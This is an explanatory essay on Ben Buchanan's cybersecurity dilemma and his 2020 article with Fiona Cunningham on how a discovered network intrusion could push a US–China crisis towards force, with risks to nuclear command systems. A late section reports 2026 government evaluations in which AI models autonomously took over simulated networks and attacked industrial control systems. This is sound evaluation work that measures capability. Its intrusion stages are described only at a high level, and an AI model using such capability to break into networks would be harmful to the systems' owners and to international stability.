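# Buchanan and Cunningham on how cyber intrusions could turn a US–China crisis into a conflict

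## Buchanan's theory: why defensive hacking looks like preparation for attack

The cybersecurity dilemma is a theory in international relations from Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Buchanan argues that states break into each other's computer networks partly to protect themselves, and that a state which finds an intruder has great difficulty telling whether the purpose is protection or preparation for an attack. An intrusion here means any unauthorised access to another party's network, whatever its purpose. Buchanan later served in the Biden White House, for a time as a special adviser on artificial intelligence, and is now a professor at SAIS, the international affairs school of Johns Hopkins University, according to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

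In 2020 Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese military strategy, applied the theory to the United States and China in an article called "Preparing the Cyber Battlefield". They asked whether, during a crisis between the two countries, discovering the other's hackers in an important network could lead either one to use force. A crisis here is a confrontation over vital interests in which time is short and the risk of war has risen sharply. Their answer was tentative, and much of it rests on the reasoning in Buchanan's book.

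### The security dilemma

Herz named the underlying problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz reasoned that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has cause to fear the others and gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too, and no group ever feels safe enough to stop.

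Jervis (1978) wrote the most influential modern account of the security dilemma, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and whatever Britain intended, any navy large enough for that could also raid a rival's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies.

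Jervis named two conditions that make the dilemma worst. The first is that offence has the advantage, so it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. A state that fears war is then better off striking than waiting. The second is that offensive and defensive forces look alike. Jervis's example was the nuclear arsenals of the 1970s. Land-based missiles could retaliate against cities or destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so a government that counted them learned little about their owner's plans. Submarine-launched missiles were much more clearly meant for retaliation, because they were probably too inaccurate at the time to destroy many military targets. Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous" when both conditions hold, because states that only want to keep what they have will buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same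 reasons to use them first.

Europe in 1914 came close to this, largely because governments wrongly believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other side's mobilisation. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns made defence far stronger, but by then governments had acted on their belief and rushed their armies into motion.

### Why states break in early, and why it frightens the victim

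Buchanan applies this reasoning to computer networks. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University quotes his book's definition in a set of reviews with Buchanan's replies (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*). By that definition, states sometimes enter one another's strategically important networks to protect their own, which threatens the other side, often unintentionally, and risks escalation. Three arguments support the claim.

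Attackers have to get into a target system early. A country can build missiles at home and send them abroad when it needs them, but a cyber weapon for a chosen target usually requires access to that target beforehand. Buchanan explains in his summary of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* for the Council on Foreign Relations that developers need this access to learn how the system works, and that they sometimes refine their code on a replica. The resulting weapon is hard to use against any other target.

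*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a reader's outline of the book, lists the stages of an intrusion in order. The attackers pick a target, develop their tools, obtain authorisation and get in. They set up a hidden channel for sending commands to their code, move from machine to machine towards the one that matters, trigger the effect and check that it worked. Finding a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker), crossing into a network with no internet connection, and moving about undetected can each take a long time. Intruders who keep their access can decide later when to carry out the last steps, so it makes sense to start well before any war. The military term for this reconnaissance and advance access is operational preparation of the environment (OPE).

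*The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) retells an example from the book, Operation Nitro Zeus. In the early Obama years, American hackers targeted Iran's Fordo nuclear facility and also penetrated the country's financial, transport and air defence systems, in case diplomacy over uranium enrichment failed. An Iranian technician who found one of these intrusions could hardly have known it was a precaution.

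Slayton thinks Buchanan understates how difficult it is for intruders to wait inside a network. Access is hard to keep on machines with no internet connection, a longer stay raises the chance of discovery, and the target may change its system at any moment and make the intruder's tool useless, perhaps by accident. She seems right, but her correction doesn't weaken the theory. If access can be lost, states have to keep breaking back in, and a state that has access during a crisis has a reason to use it soon.

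Defenders also have reason to break into an adversary's networks, because it is much easier to stop a hacking operation if they know about it in advance. Buchanan cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) got into computers from which Chinese operators were launching intrusions. The agency learned whom they had already hit, whom they meant to hit next, what tools they used and something about the operators themselves. Kello argues that a government can watch troops from a satellite but has to be inside another state's networks to judge its hacking capabilities.

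Slayton objects to this narrow definition of defensive hacking, questioning how much state hacking fits it. In the Stuxnet operation, the United States and Israel entered the networks of Iran's enrichment facilities to prevent an Iranian bomb. Chinese industrial spies seek economic and sometimes military gain. Neither kind of intrusion was meant to protect the intruders' own computers. The NSA case shows that defensive intrusions happen, but not how common they are. Buchanan's argument requires only that some intrusions are defensive and that they look like the others. If few intrusions are defensive, a state that does hack for defense is worse off, because its victim has good reason to assume another motive.

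The last argument is that every intrusion into an important network threatens its victim. Buchanan points to the attacks that wiped computers at Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company, none of which needed more access than a defensive intrusion would. The victim knows that an intruder who came to spy could use the same access to do damage. A state that finds an intrusion therefore has trouble telling espionage from OPE, which is the distinction problem. In older rivalries, governments could usually learn what weapons the other side had, even while they doubted its intentions. In Kello's account of the book's point, governments know that a rival has a hacking arsenal but not its full strength or its targets. Buchanan argues that the conclusion the victim's leaders reach will depend on how far they trust the intruder, how critical the network is and how much they fear intrusions in general.

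Buchanan holds that two states that want only to be left alone, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. Suppose state A hears that state B's army has trained a hacking unit. To learn what the unit is planning, A's hackers enter B's military network, copy some files and leave a small program behind so that they can return. B's technicians find the program and see that it gives a stranger control of machines the army would need in a war, but they don't know that A's government ordered its hackers to look and touch nothing. If B wrongly assumes espionage, its forces may lose their communications on the first day of fighting, which is worse than the wasted effort and soured relations that would follow from wrongly assuming an attack. B therefore assumes an attack, cleans its network and sends its own hackers into A's, both to find out what A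 intends and to have access it can use if war comes. When A discovers them, its first suspicion of B looks well founded. Both governments have acted sensibly at every step, yet each now has better evidence of the other's hostility than it had at the start.

This may do little harm in quiet times. Jervis observed that states that can survive being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and states can survive most breaches. It becomes dangerous when the intruder is in a network the state could not fight a war without, and its leaders have only hours to decide what the intruder wants.

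### Remedies

Buchanan is among the scholars who think that good policy can ease the security dilemma, though not abolish it. He argues that the familiar methods work badly for hacking. States could relax if they thought defence had the advantage, but their officials tend to believe that offence does. They could agree to hold only defensive tools, but the difference between offensive and defensive tools often lies only in the operator's intention. Arms control needs verification, which Kello notes is hard because code has almost no physical mass. A government could show its weapons voluntarily, but a rival that has seen a hacking tool can block it. Buchanan also doesn't expect much from the theory that democracies are open and rarely fight, because a state's misplaced confidence in its own political system could make the dilemma worse. States also have not settled what counts as normal behaviour.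 Governments eventually reached a common understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile defences meant, but Slayton reports from Buchanan's book that they have reached very little agreement about cyber weapons.

Buchanan's proposals are modest. He argues that governments should raise their baseline defences. Most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that the victim could in principle have patched, so ordinary upkeep would shut out many intruders. The most capable states should also build trust in pairs and signal peaceful intentions by giving up some advantage, for instance by enabling stronger encryption or by disclosing a zero-day so that the maker can repair it. A government that discloses a flaw gives up a possible weapon, which an aggressor would hesitate to do. However, a rival cannot tell how many other flaws the government has kept secret.

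Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Rosato thinks this explains their behaviour better than offence-defence theory, the tradition to which Jervis's two conditions belong. If Rosato is right, Buchanan has good reason to expect the rivalry between hackers, but less reason to hope that governments can calm it.

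### What the reviewers disputed

All three reviewers in the 2018 roundtable published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF praised the book but disagreed with Buchanan about its implications. Slayton disputed the common belief that cyberspace favours the attacker. She argues that cyberspace is not uniform. Entering a network on the internet is much easier than entering an isolated one in a hostile country, and a well-managed organisation can make its own defence cheaper. One can therefore compare a particular attacker with a particular defender, but say little about cyberspace as a whole. She also finds the book inconsistent, since it emphasises the attacker's difficulties and recommends baseline defences that would ultimately fail if attackers always had the advantage.

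Buchanan replied that he agreed about particular pairs and had never meant to claim a general advantage. What counts is whether policymakers believe in one, and he had found the belief in Barack Obama, in senior military and intelligence leaders and in Chinese doctrine. As theory the reply succeeds. In 1914 the offensive was weak and belief in it was enough. (Kello, a friendly reader, also took Buchanan to accept the attacker's advantage as a fact, so the book left room for the misunderstanding.)

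But if perception matters most, its sources matter too, and Buchanan's answer about them is weaker. Slayton had pointed out that people often claim offence has the advantage in order to get money and authority, and that security companies profit from alarm. Buchanan answered that competing companies often agree in their analyses and that many researchers have no profit motive. This defends the reports as evidence about intrusions, but it doesn't address the possibility that domestic politics and marketing feed the fear. If they do, trust between governments would remove only part of it. Buchanan also didn't respond to an argument that Slayton took from the political scientist Erik Gartzke: if attacking armies depend more on command and control than defending ones, easy hacking would help the defence on the battlefield and so ease the wider dilemma.

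Nina Kollars of Franklin & Marshall College asked about non-state actors. Skilled hackers move between government work, private firms and their own projects. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices, disrupted service for thousands of companies, and the journalist Brian Krebs traced it to a fight over customers who play Minecraft. A victim may therefore be unsure how closely an intruder works with any government, and Kollars suggests that this uncertainty may lead the victim to hold back.

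Buchanan welcomed this line of research but doubted that individuals have much power. He wrote that only China could have built its national internet filter and then used it to attack the website GitHub in 2015. His argument about power is persuasive, but Kollars's point still holds because it requires only that the victim cannot tell who sent the intruder. It is less clear whether that uncertainty leads to restraint. In the 1998 episode called Solar Sunrise, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were responsible, but the culprits were mostly teenagers. Hackers outside government could therefore cause the same alarm that Buchanan describes between states.

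The most serious criticism came from Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto. He accepts that states will keep breaking into each other's networks but argues that Buchanan has not shown how this leads to war. Governments that suffered disruptive attacks or large espionage campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated with restraint. American and Soviet intelligence services fought each other throughout the Cold War. Each side learned what the other cared about, and their constant intelligence contest may have spared both a worse conflict. Spies with good access have reason to avoid sabotage, because a failed attempt would expose the methods their spying depends on. Lindsay also questions whether high stakes must push frightened leaders towards escalation. If a victim learns from an intrusion that its rival would have a decisive advantage in war, or cares more about the issue,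 it has reason to make concessions.

Buchanan called the evidence mixed. He granted that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a physical strike. But officials often describe espionage in the language of war, as a deputy defence secretary did over the Russian operation Moonlight Maze. Buchanan feared such a misreading in a crisis already under way. This is only a partial answer, because it shows that officials misread intrusions but not that a misreading has led any government to use force. Buchanan also does not address the point about concessions.

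The record of restraint that Lindsay cites is not strong evidence either, because most of it comes from outside the conditions that worry Buchanan, which are intrusions into vital systems during an unstable crisis. A victim that has found the intruder can also try to expel it, which may remove the advantage that, in Lindsay's argument, would lead the victim to make concessions. The victim may want to act before the intruder finds another way in. Whether leaders fight or concede would then depend on what they think the intruder can still do and how long they have to find out.

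## From a discovered intrusion to the use of force

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham's 2020 article, starts with two governments in a crisis, when technicians working for one find the other's code in a network that matters for war. The article traces how the discovery might lead leaders to use force, whether cyber or conventional, and how they might decide against it.

### Why the intruder is already there

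The argument depends on OPE, the reconnaissance and advance access that precede an attack. In 2010 the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the armed forces to use a standard term for it. The Pentagon defines OPE as "non-intelligence" activity that includes finding out how a target's data, networks and physical structures are arranged, to identify weaknesses, and taking steps to secure access to a system, or control of it, during expected hostilities. Under this definition, only purpose separates OPE from espionage, since spies also map networks and leave themselves a way back in.

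Stuxnet shows how much preparation a precise attack can take. It made Iranian centrifuges fail and sent reassuring readings to the plant's monitoring equipment so that the operators would not discover why, as the nuclear policy specialist James Acton (2020) notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. Its developers had to know how the plant ran, and the finished code was so specific to its target that it could not have attacked even North Korean centrifuges. The security firm Kaspersky found evidence that other code had spied on Iranian targets beforehand, and Buchanan and Cunningham say the reconnaissance took months if not years.

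Hackers also cut the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. A detailed review of the 2015 attack concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise, because it let them hit several sites in a coordinated sequence. In 2016 they used custom code to automate the work. Buchanan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 interview, that the first operation was entirely manual and the second entirely automated, though the second outage lasted only about an hour. The 2016 attack still required reconnaissance, because the code depended on its makers' understanding of Ukraine's industrial control systems.

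Some attacks need no OPE. In 2012, Iranian hackers hit American banks with denial-of-service attacks, which overload a site with traffic, but these did little damage. For serious attacks, Buchanan and Cunningham think it is almost certainly too late to begin OPE once a crisis has started. But governments are more likely to discover an intrusion during a crisis, because they expect trouble and search their networks harder. Leaders may therefore learn of an intrusion when tensions are already high, even if the intruder has done nothing new for a year.

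### What the victim can find out

Suppose an American and a Chinese military aircraft collide near Taiwan and both governments put forces on alert. On the third day, Chinese technicians find foreign code in the network that the PLA's regional command would use to direct a war over the island. American operators put it there two years ago to watch for signs of an invasion, and they have orders to do nothing else with it.

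The Chinese investigators look for signs of the intruder's purpose. More traffic between the code and its controllers might mean that an attack is near, but ordinary spying can produce the same pattern. An intrusion that began during the crisis, or that the intruder made little effort to hide, would suggest a plan to use it soon. This one is old and well hidden, which fits long-term spying and preparation for sabotage equally well. The type of network sometimes helps. The control system of a power station holds few secrets, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack, whereas a military command network is a valuable target for both spying and sabotage.

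Washington has good reason not to explain an intrusion, because it would have to admit which network it had entered and why, and the PLA could use that information to remove the Americans from the network. Beijing would have little reason to believe an explanation anyway, because an intruder can turn access gained for one purpose to another without any visible sign. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout began as an espionage operation. Acton adds that even if investigators establish that a piece of malware can only spy, an intruder could use the same vulnerability to install something worse until they find and fix it.

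### Four ways the crisis could go

Most scholars agree that leaders in this position could not rule out OPE, but they disagree about what the leaders would do next. Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish four possibilities, based on how serious the threat looks and what other reasons the leaders have to fight or hold back.

| Pathway | How leaders see the intrusion | Their other interests | Result |
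|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | Not enough to make them use force | Force |
| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | Favour force | Force |
| Restraint because the threat seems minor | Bluster, or damage they can absorb | Not needed to explain the restraint | No force |
| Restraint because other interests outweigh the threat | A serious threat | Favour restraint | No force |

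In the Taiwan illustration, inadvertent escalation would start with Chinese leaders who want to negotiate until they learn about the code. They then fear that the regional command could lose its communications in the first hour of a war, so they order a cyber attack on American military logistics while their own network still works. Washington thought of its code as routine surveillance, so it sees the attack as unprovoked. Chinese leaders might also strike first if the code really were OPE and they had understood its purpose correctly.

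Leaders could give the same order even if the code hardly worried them. The command has backup links, and in a calmer month they would have let the intrusion pass. But they think the Americans are about to make a show of force and want to act first, and the intrusion strengthens the case for doing so. This is deliberate escalation, but an outsider would have trouble telling it from inadvertent escalation, because the difference depends on what the leaders would have done without their other motives.

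If technicians instead tell the leaders that an attack would disable the network for an afternoon, the leaders might decide that they can absorb the damage, or that their threat of retaliation will deter the Americans from attacking. They might even find the code reassuring, as a sign that Washington prefers cyber operations to armed force.

The leaders could also hold back even if they believe the Americans can cripple the command. They may expect to lose a war, or care too little about the collision to fight one. Other rivals also hack China, and a few days may not be enough to establish whose code this is. Moderates in the leadership can also use the uncertainty to point out that the code may only be for espionage.

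A state that finds an intruder is more likely to escalate deliberately when it has the stronger conventional forces, faces only one serious rival in cyberspace or has a great deal at stake. Buchanan and Cunningham chose the United States and China partly because their conventional forces are becoming more equal, so military weakness is less likely to hold China back. If finding an intruder would not push American or Chinese leaders towards force, it probably would not do so between most other pairs of states.

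### Why leaders might strike

Buchanan and Cunningham give four mechanisms for inadvertent escalation. The most obvious is fear of a military disadvantage. Leaders need only conclude that ignoring the intruder will worsen their chances in a war. A weaker state might lose forces it needs to avoid defeat, and a stronger one might lose the advanced weapons that would give it a decisive victory. Either would prefer to identify the intruder and clean the network first, but that takes time.

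This reasoning has a gap, because bombing an airfield does not remove code from a command network and might lead the intruder to trigger it. A state could still gain from using a compromised system before it fails, or from trying to destroy the units that would carry out the cyber attack. It could also strike to warn the rival to stop, but that would not directly secure the network. Leaders who thought it through might prefer to disconnect the network and use their backups. The fear of disadvantage is therefore most dangerous where a state has no good backup and already expects a war.

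Leaders may also assume hostile intent. They have just watched the rival do whatever caused the crisis, so they are ready to believe the code is OPE. They may then take the code as a sign that a conventional attack is coming and give up on diplomacy.

The effect of emotion is less predictable. Buchanan and Cunningham draw on the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that cyber operations provoke fear, anger and surprise. Surprised people are more likely to think an act was deliberate and to blame someone for it. Angry people take more risks and are more inclined to retaliate, but frightened people become pessimistic and avoid risk, which could lead them to negotiate. Individuals also differ in how prone they are to each feeling, so emotion leads only some leaders to use force.

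Finally, top officials may know too little about cyber operations. An intrusion that specialists regard as routine can alarm a senior official who lacks their expertise, and the people who defend military networks may not be present to explain it. Robert Work, a US deputy defence secretary, once described fairly low-level operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs". Officials who know too little could also underestimate a dangerous intrusion.

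The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge doubts that technology forces leaders to escalate. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, she concludes from historical cases that new weapons are more likely to be an "intervening variable", and that the pressure to escalate comes from policy or military doctrine. In her view, states that want to raise the risk of escalation look for weapons that let them do so, or turn to such weapons once a conflict is under way.

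Hidden access fits this account only in part. A government cannot put pressure on a rival with an intrusion that it is trying to conceal, so OPE is a poor tool for deliberately raising risk. But a victim that already wanted to fight could seize on the discovery. Talmadge also grants that technology can speed up pressures that have other causes, and a crisis over Taiwan would involve many such pressures. The objection therefore leaves room for a more modest claim, that finding an intruder could cut short negotiations or tip a divided leadership towards force.

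### Nuclear command networks

Discovering an intrusion would be most dangerous in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning of attack and direct nuclear forces. Acton explains that China and Russia already fear that the United States could destroy many of their nuclear weapons in a first strike and intercept the rest. Hackers could help such a strike by finding mobile missiles or delaying retaliation. Acton doubts that they could do more than delay it, because nuclear states have several communication systems and could find ways to launch without electronics. But a government that believes, even wrongly, that it is about to lose its deterrent may threaten to use nuclear weapons, disperse them or even fire some.

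Acton describes three new ways a state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. One is to mistake spying for an attack. Each side has a purely defensive reason to watch the other's nuclear forces, especially in a crisis, and hacking, unlike satellites, may let it watch continuously. Even a victim that knew the intrusion was only for spying might worry that the stolen data would guide a strike. It would also know that some of its defences had failed, whereas a state that hides missiles from satellites seldom learns whether the camouflage worked.

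Malware could also spread by accident from a conventional military network into a nuclear one. Every nuclear state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and the United States uses some of its communication and early-warning systems for both kinds of operation. Cutting a network off from others only reduces the danger. In the Taiwan illustration, if the regional command also passed orders to nuclear-capable missiles, Americans who entered its network only to watch for an invasion might end up inside China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system.

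The third danger is that a state blames its opponent for someone else's operation. China, Russia and North Korea have reason to enter American nuclear networks, so Washington could find Russian code there during a crisis with China and suspect Beijing. American officials made this kind of mistake in the Solar Sunrise case.

Leaders who think their rival can attack without being detected may blame it for a fault in ageing equipment, even when there has been no intrusion. Such a false alarm could persist, because no event would disprove it in the way that the absence of missiles disproves a false warning of a missile attack.

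The United States is less afraid of losing its whole arsenal, but its leaders might see interference with early-warning systems as an attempt to blind American missile defences before a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, official US policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3).

Acton mainly proposes restraint. The president should personally decide on any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or NC3. Experts on how foreign leaders think should help assess the risk, because the hackers who plan an operation seldom have that training. Planners should also always offer an alternative that avoids nuclear systems. States can also keep less information that spies could steal. The US Navy does not track its missile submarines on patrol, and armies could choose not to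 track their mobile missiles.

Governments might later agree not to hack each other's NC3. Nobody could verify this in the usual way, but Acton thinks that fear of discovery and retaliation in kind could enforce it. The precedent is the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2018 an American intelligence centre judged that Chinese hacking had fallen below its earlier level. That promise was easier to keep because neither country needed stolen trade secrets to survive a war. Enforcing an NC3 agreement would also depend on countries discovering intrusions, which is what makes hacking NC3 so dangerous, so it would work better in quiet years than in a crisis. Acton concedes that the proposals are almost certainly not enough to solve the problem.

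### Is preparation still slow?

Buchanan and Cunningham assumed that OPE takes months or years. Results from 2026 suggest that AI can do parts of it much faster. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI planted no route in, yet two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

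Models have also made progress in attacking industrial control systems, the kind of system disrupted by Stuxnet and by the cyberattacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on such a system in three of ten attempts.

The company-network test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Safeguards would matter little to a state that had its own model, but military networks have defenders. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top class.

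Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, said in the ChinaTalk interview that the evidence for AI's usefulness at every stage of an operation had become far stronger. He thought a state with a model like Mythos would probably use it to gather intelligence and establish a quiet, lasting presence in its rivals' networks. That would mean more of the intrusions that worried him and Cunningham in 2020. Armed forces are interested in using AI, and US Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Axios that the command was building systems that let its operators switch between models from different suppliers.

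Lennart Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Maschmeyer argues that current models are much better at detection, which defenders need, than at deception, which attackers need. AI would then let attackers hack with fewer resources but not more effectively, especially when states attack well-protected targets. Maschmeyer wrote in April, and the December results count against the related claim that models struggle with original work. Those results provide little evidence about deception, because AISI's network had nobody to deceive.

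British officials are more worried about attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Two months later the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none exploited a new kind of weakness. These reports concern organisations in general and reveal little about the best-defended military systems.

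An isolated military network poses problems that AISI's simulated company network left out. Attackers have to get code onto it, perhaps through a supplier or an insider, and AI does not obviously make that quicker. They may never have seen the equipment, and may have to stay hidden for months from people looking for them. The AISI result therefore does not show that a model could break into NC3 in a day. The result makes quick preparation more plausible against the ordinary networks that armed forces use for transport and supplies, though this is an inference from a simulated company.

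We can also only infer how faster preparation would affect a crisis. States would have less need to break in years ahead, so there might be fewer old intrusions to discover. But a state that expelled an intruder could no longer count on months of safety. In the Taiwan illustration, Chinese leaders who cleaned their network might expect the Americans back within days, which would give them more reason to act at once. AI could also help them work out sooner what the code could do, but not what Washington meant to do with it. With better detection, states would find more intrusions during a crisis, including harmless ones. Maschmeyer also warns that if defenders do gain the upper hand, attackers who seldom get in may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

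## What American and Chinese documents show

The United States and China have not yet faced the kind of crisis that Buchanan and Cunningham describe. Their last serious military confrontation came in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea, and neither country began building offensive cyber forces until the mid-2000s. Researchers have run surveys and simulations on how people react to hacking, but mostly with Americans, and a survey cannot easily reproduce the pressure of a great-power crisis.

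For *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham read American and Chinese leaders' speeches, military doctrine, and rules for approving cyber operations. They reasoned that a government that saw the danger would worry about any intruder, recognise that spying is hard to tell from preparing an attack, and perhaps have procedures to stop its own hackers from provoking a fight. They also checked whether the two governments had ways to correct each other's mistakes.

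Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that a government that writes nothing about a danger may have overlooked it, or may have considered it and judged it small. This weakness in their method hardly affects the findings about the United States, whose officials have written a good deal, but the findings about China depend heavily on how they interpret a lack of writing.

### The American directives

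Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The White House published only a fact sheet, which stressed restraint and did not mention offensive operations. Edward Snowden leaked the full text the following year. In it, Obama instructed agencies to identify foreign targets of national importance and to build and maintain the means of attacking them. PPD-20 noted that this could take considerable time if agencies did not already have access to a target, so Obama was in effect authorising OPE.

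The directive also required the president's approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property or the economy, harm to foreign policy, and "significant responsive actions against the United States". The last item obliged officials to consider how a victim would react. The rule covered spying as well as attacks, so an espionage operation inside a Chinese command network could have needed Obama's approval. But an agency that expected its hackers to stay hidden could easily have decided that there would be no consequences. Buchanan and Cunningham concede that outsiders cannot know how agencies interpreted the rule.

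In 2018 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which delegated more of these decisions to the Pentagon. The text was still secret when Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, but a general on the Joint Staff explained that proposals under Obama had to go through a series of interdepartmental committees and "anyone could stop the process along the way", whereas commanders could now move much faster. Congress had also loosened the rules on preparation. Vincent Stewart, a former deputy head of US Cyber Command, said new legislation let the command carry out OPE much more broadly against rival states, after earlier limits on its use outside counterterrorism.

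Cyber Command's commander, Paul Nakasone, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote in 2020 that they took the risk of escalation seriously and were confident of managing it. The command believed that adversaries constantly hacked the United States but stayed below the threshold of armed conflict, and that American efforts to stop them would not lead anyone to cross it. Critics replied that the threshold is less clear than the command assumes.

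Buchanan and Cunningham raise a better objection, that Cyber Command's confidence may have come from mistaking the effect of American military superiority for a property of cyber operations. Other states put up with American hacking for years, but they were also much weaker in conventional arms. If China held back because it expected to lose a war, its restraint is a poor guide to how it would behave now that the military balance is more even.

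American officials were far less relaxed about foreign hackers than about their own. After Russians got into Pentagon systems in 2015, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said that it could not be good to have anyone inside American networks, whatever their motive. Officials thus treated an intruder's motive as almost irrelevant when the United States was hacked, but trusted that the targets of American hacking would react calmly.

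### What PLA writers have published

In a 2016 speech, Xi Jinping described the distinction problem from the victim's side. He said that a weakness in a network could stay hidden for years, and that China did not know who had come in, whether they were friend or enemy, or what they had done there. He implied that such an intruder could lie dormant and be "activated whenever".

PLA writers understand OPE well, though they do not use the term for their own operations. Specialists from PLA institutes wrote in a 2015 book that an attack with significant effects needs ample preparation, and that this preparation calls for deeper reconnaissance and much more concealment than spying does. In a crisis, a Chinese investigator who had learned from such a book might mistake an unusually well-hidden spy for a saboteur, although a careful spy would hide just as well.

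The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's main research institute, the Academy of Military Science, contains the clearest statement of the distinction problem. The academy's scholars wrote that cyber surveillance and cyber attack work on "essentially identical" principles, and that an operator may need only to press a key to turn one into the other. Yet they also wrote that every country carries out cyber reconnaissance and that the chance of this causing a crisis or a war "is not high". Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the scholars did not try to reconcile the two statements.

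PLA writers also seem less sure than Cyber Command that peace and war are separate conditions in cyberspace. In a 2017 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, the editors wrote that cyber warfare already exists in peacetime, intensifies as war approaches and often merges into the war itself. Two other PLA authors thought it very hard to say when a war begins if each side has already planted back doors in the other's systems. American operators who believe they are safely below the threshold of war could therefore be dealing with officers who doubt that such a threshold exists in cyberspace.

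Civilian and academic writers in China have discussed escalation more directly, and many are sceptical of the risk. Liu Yangyue, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, used the same data as Western scholars and concluded that states do not inevitably assume the worst after a cyber attack. He also rejected the argument that a victim would escalate to prevent further attacks. But he did worry about mistaken identity, and thought an unintended crisis could start if a country happened to discover a third party's hackers during a military operation, as the Americans did in the Solar Sunrise case.

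### Ignorance, confidence or secrecy

Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese text that examined what might happen if a rival discovered a PLA intrusion during a crisis, and no sign of procedures for that event. They accept that Chinese officers may think the risk is small, but consider it more likely that the officers are unaware of it. PLA cyber doctrine was young, and Buchanan and Cunningham thought the PLA was probably still rewriting it. The strongest reason is that Chinese experts in the older, more developed fields of nuclear strategy and crisis management have also tended to overlook inadvertent escalation, which suggests that the oversight extends well beyond hacking.

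The inference still goes beyond the evidence in the sources. The 2013 book does make a judgment about the risk, though with little argument, and Liu considered the Western argument before rejecting it. Other Chinese experts also considered and rejected it, objecting that it rested on deduction and lacked evidence, according to a report by Li Bin and Zhao Tong that Buchanan and Cunningham quote. In 2019, Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Lyu Jinghua, a former PLA colonel, warned in the journal *China Military Science* that an adversary might mistake intelligence gathering for an attack or preparations for one.

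Secrecy is another possible explanation, since Buchanan and Cunningham are comparing a leaked American directive, PPD-20, with Chinese textbooks. Beijing does not officially admit that the PLA has offensive cyber forces, so it could hardly publish rules for keeping them from starting a war. Public documents can be misleading, as the American case shows. A Chinese scholar who had only the fact sheet on PPD-20 would have learned nothing about the preparation of attacks, or about the approval rule that is now the best evidence of American caution.

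*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues 2021), a joint study by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, reports on four years of meetings between American and Chinese experts about cyber threats to nuclear command networks (NC3). The Chinese participants included scholars from the PLA's National Defense University. The two teams agreed on a text in both languages, which includes the danger that a state might mistake spying inside NC3 for an attack. The Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea of a mutual promise to stay out of each other's core NC3 systems, but most of the Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical.

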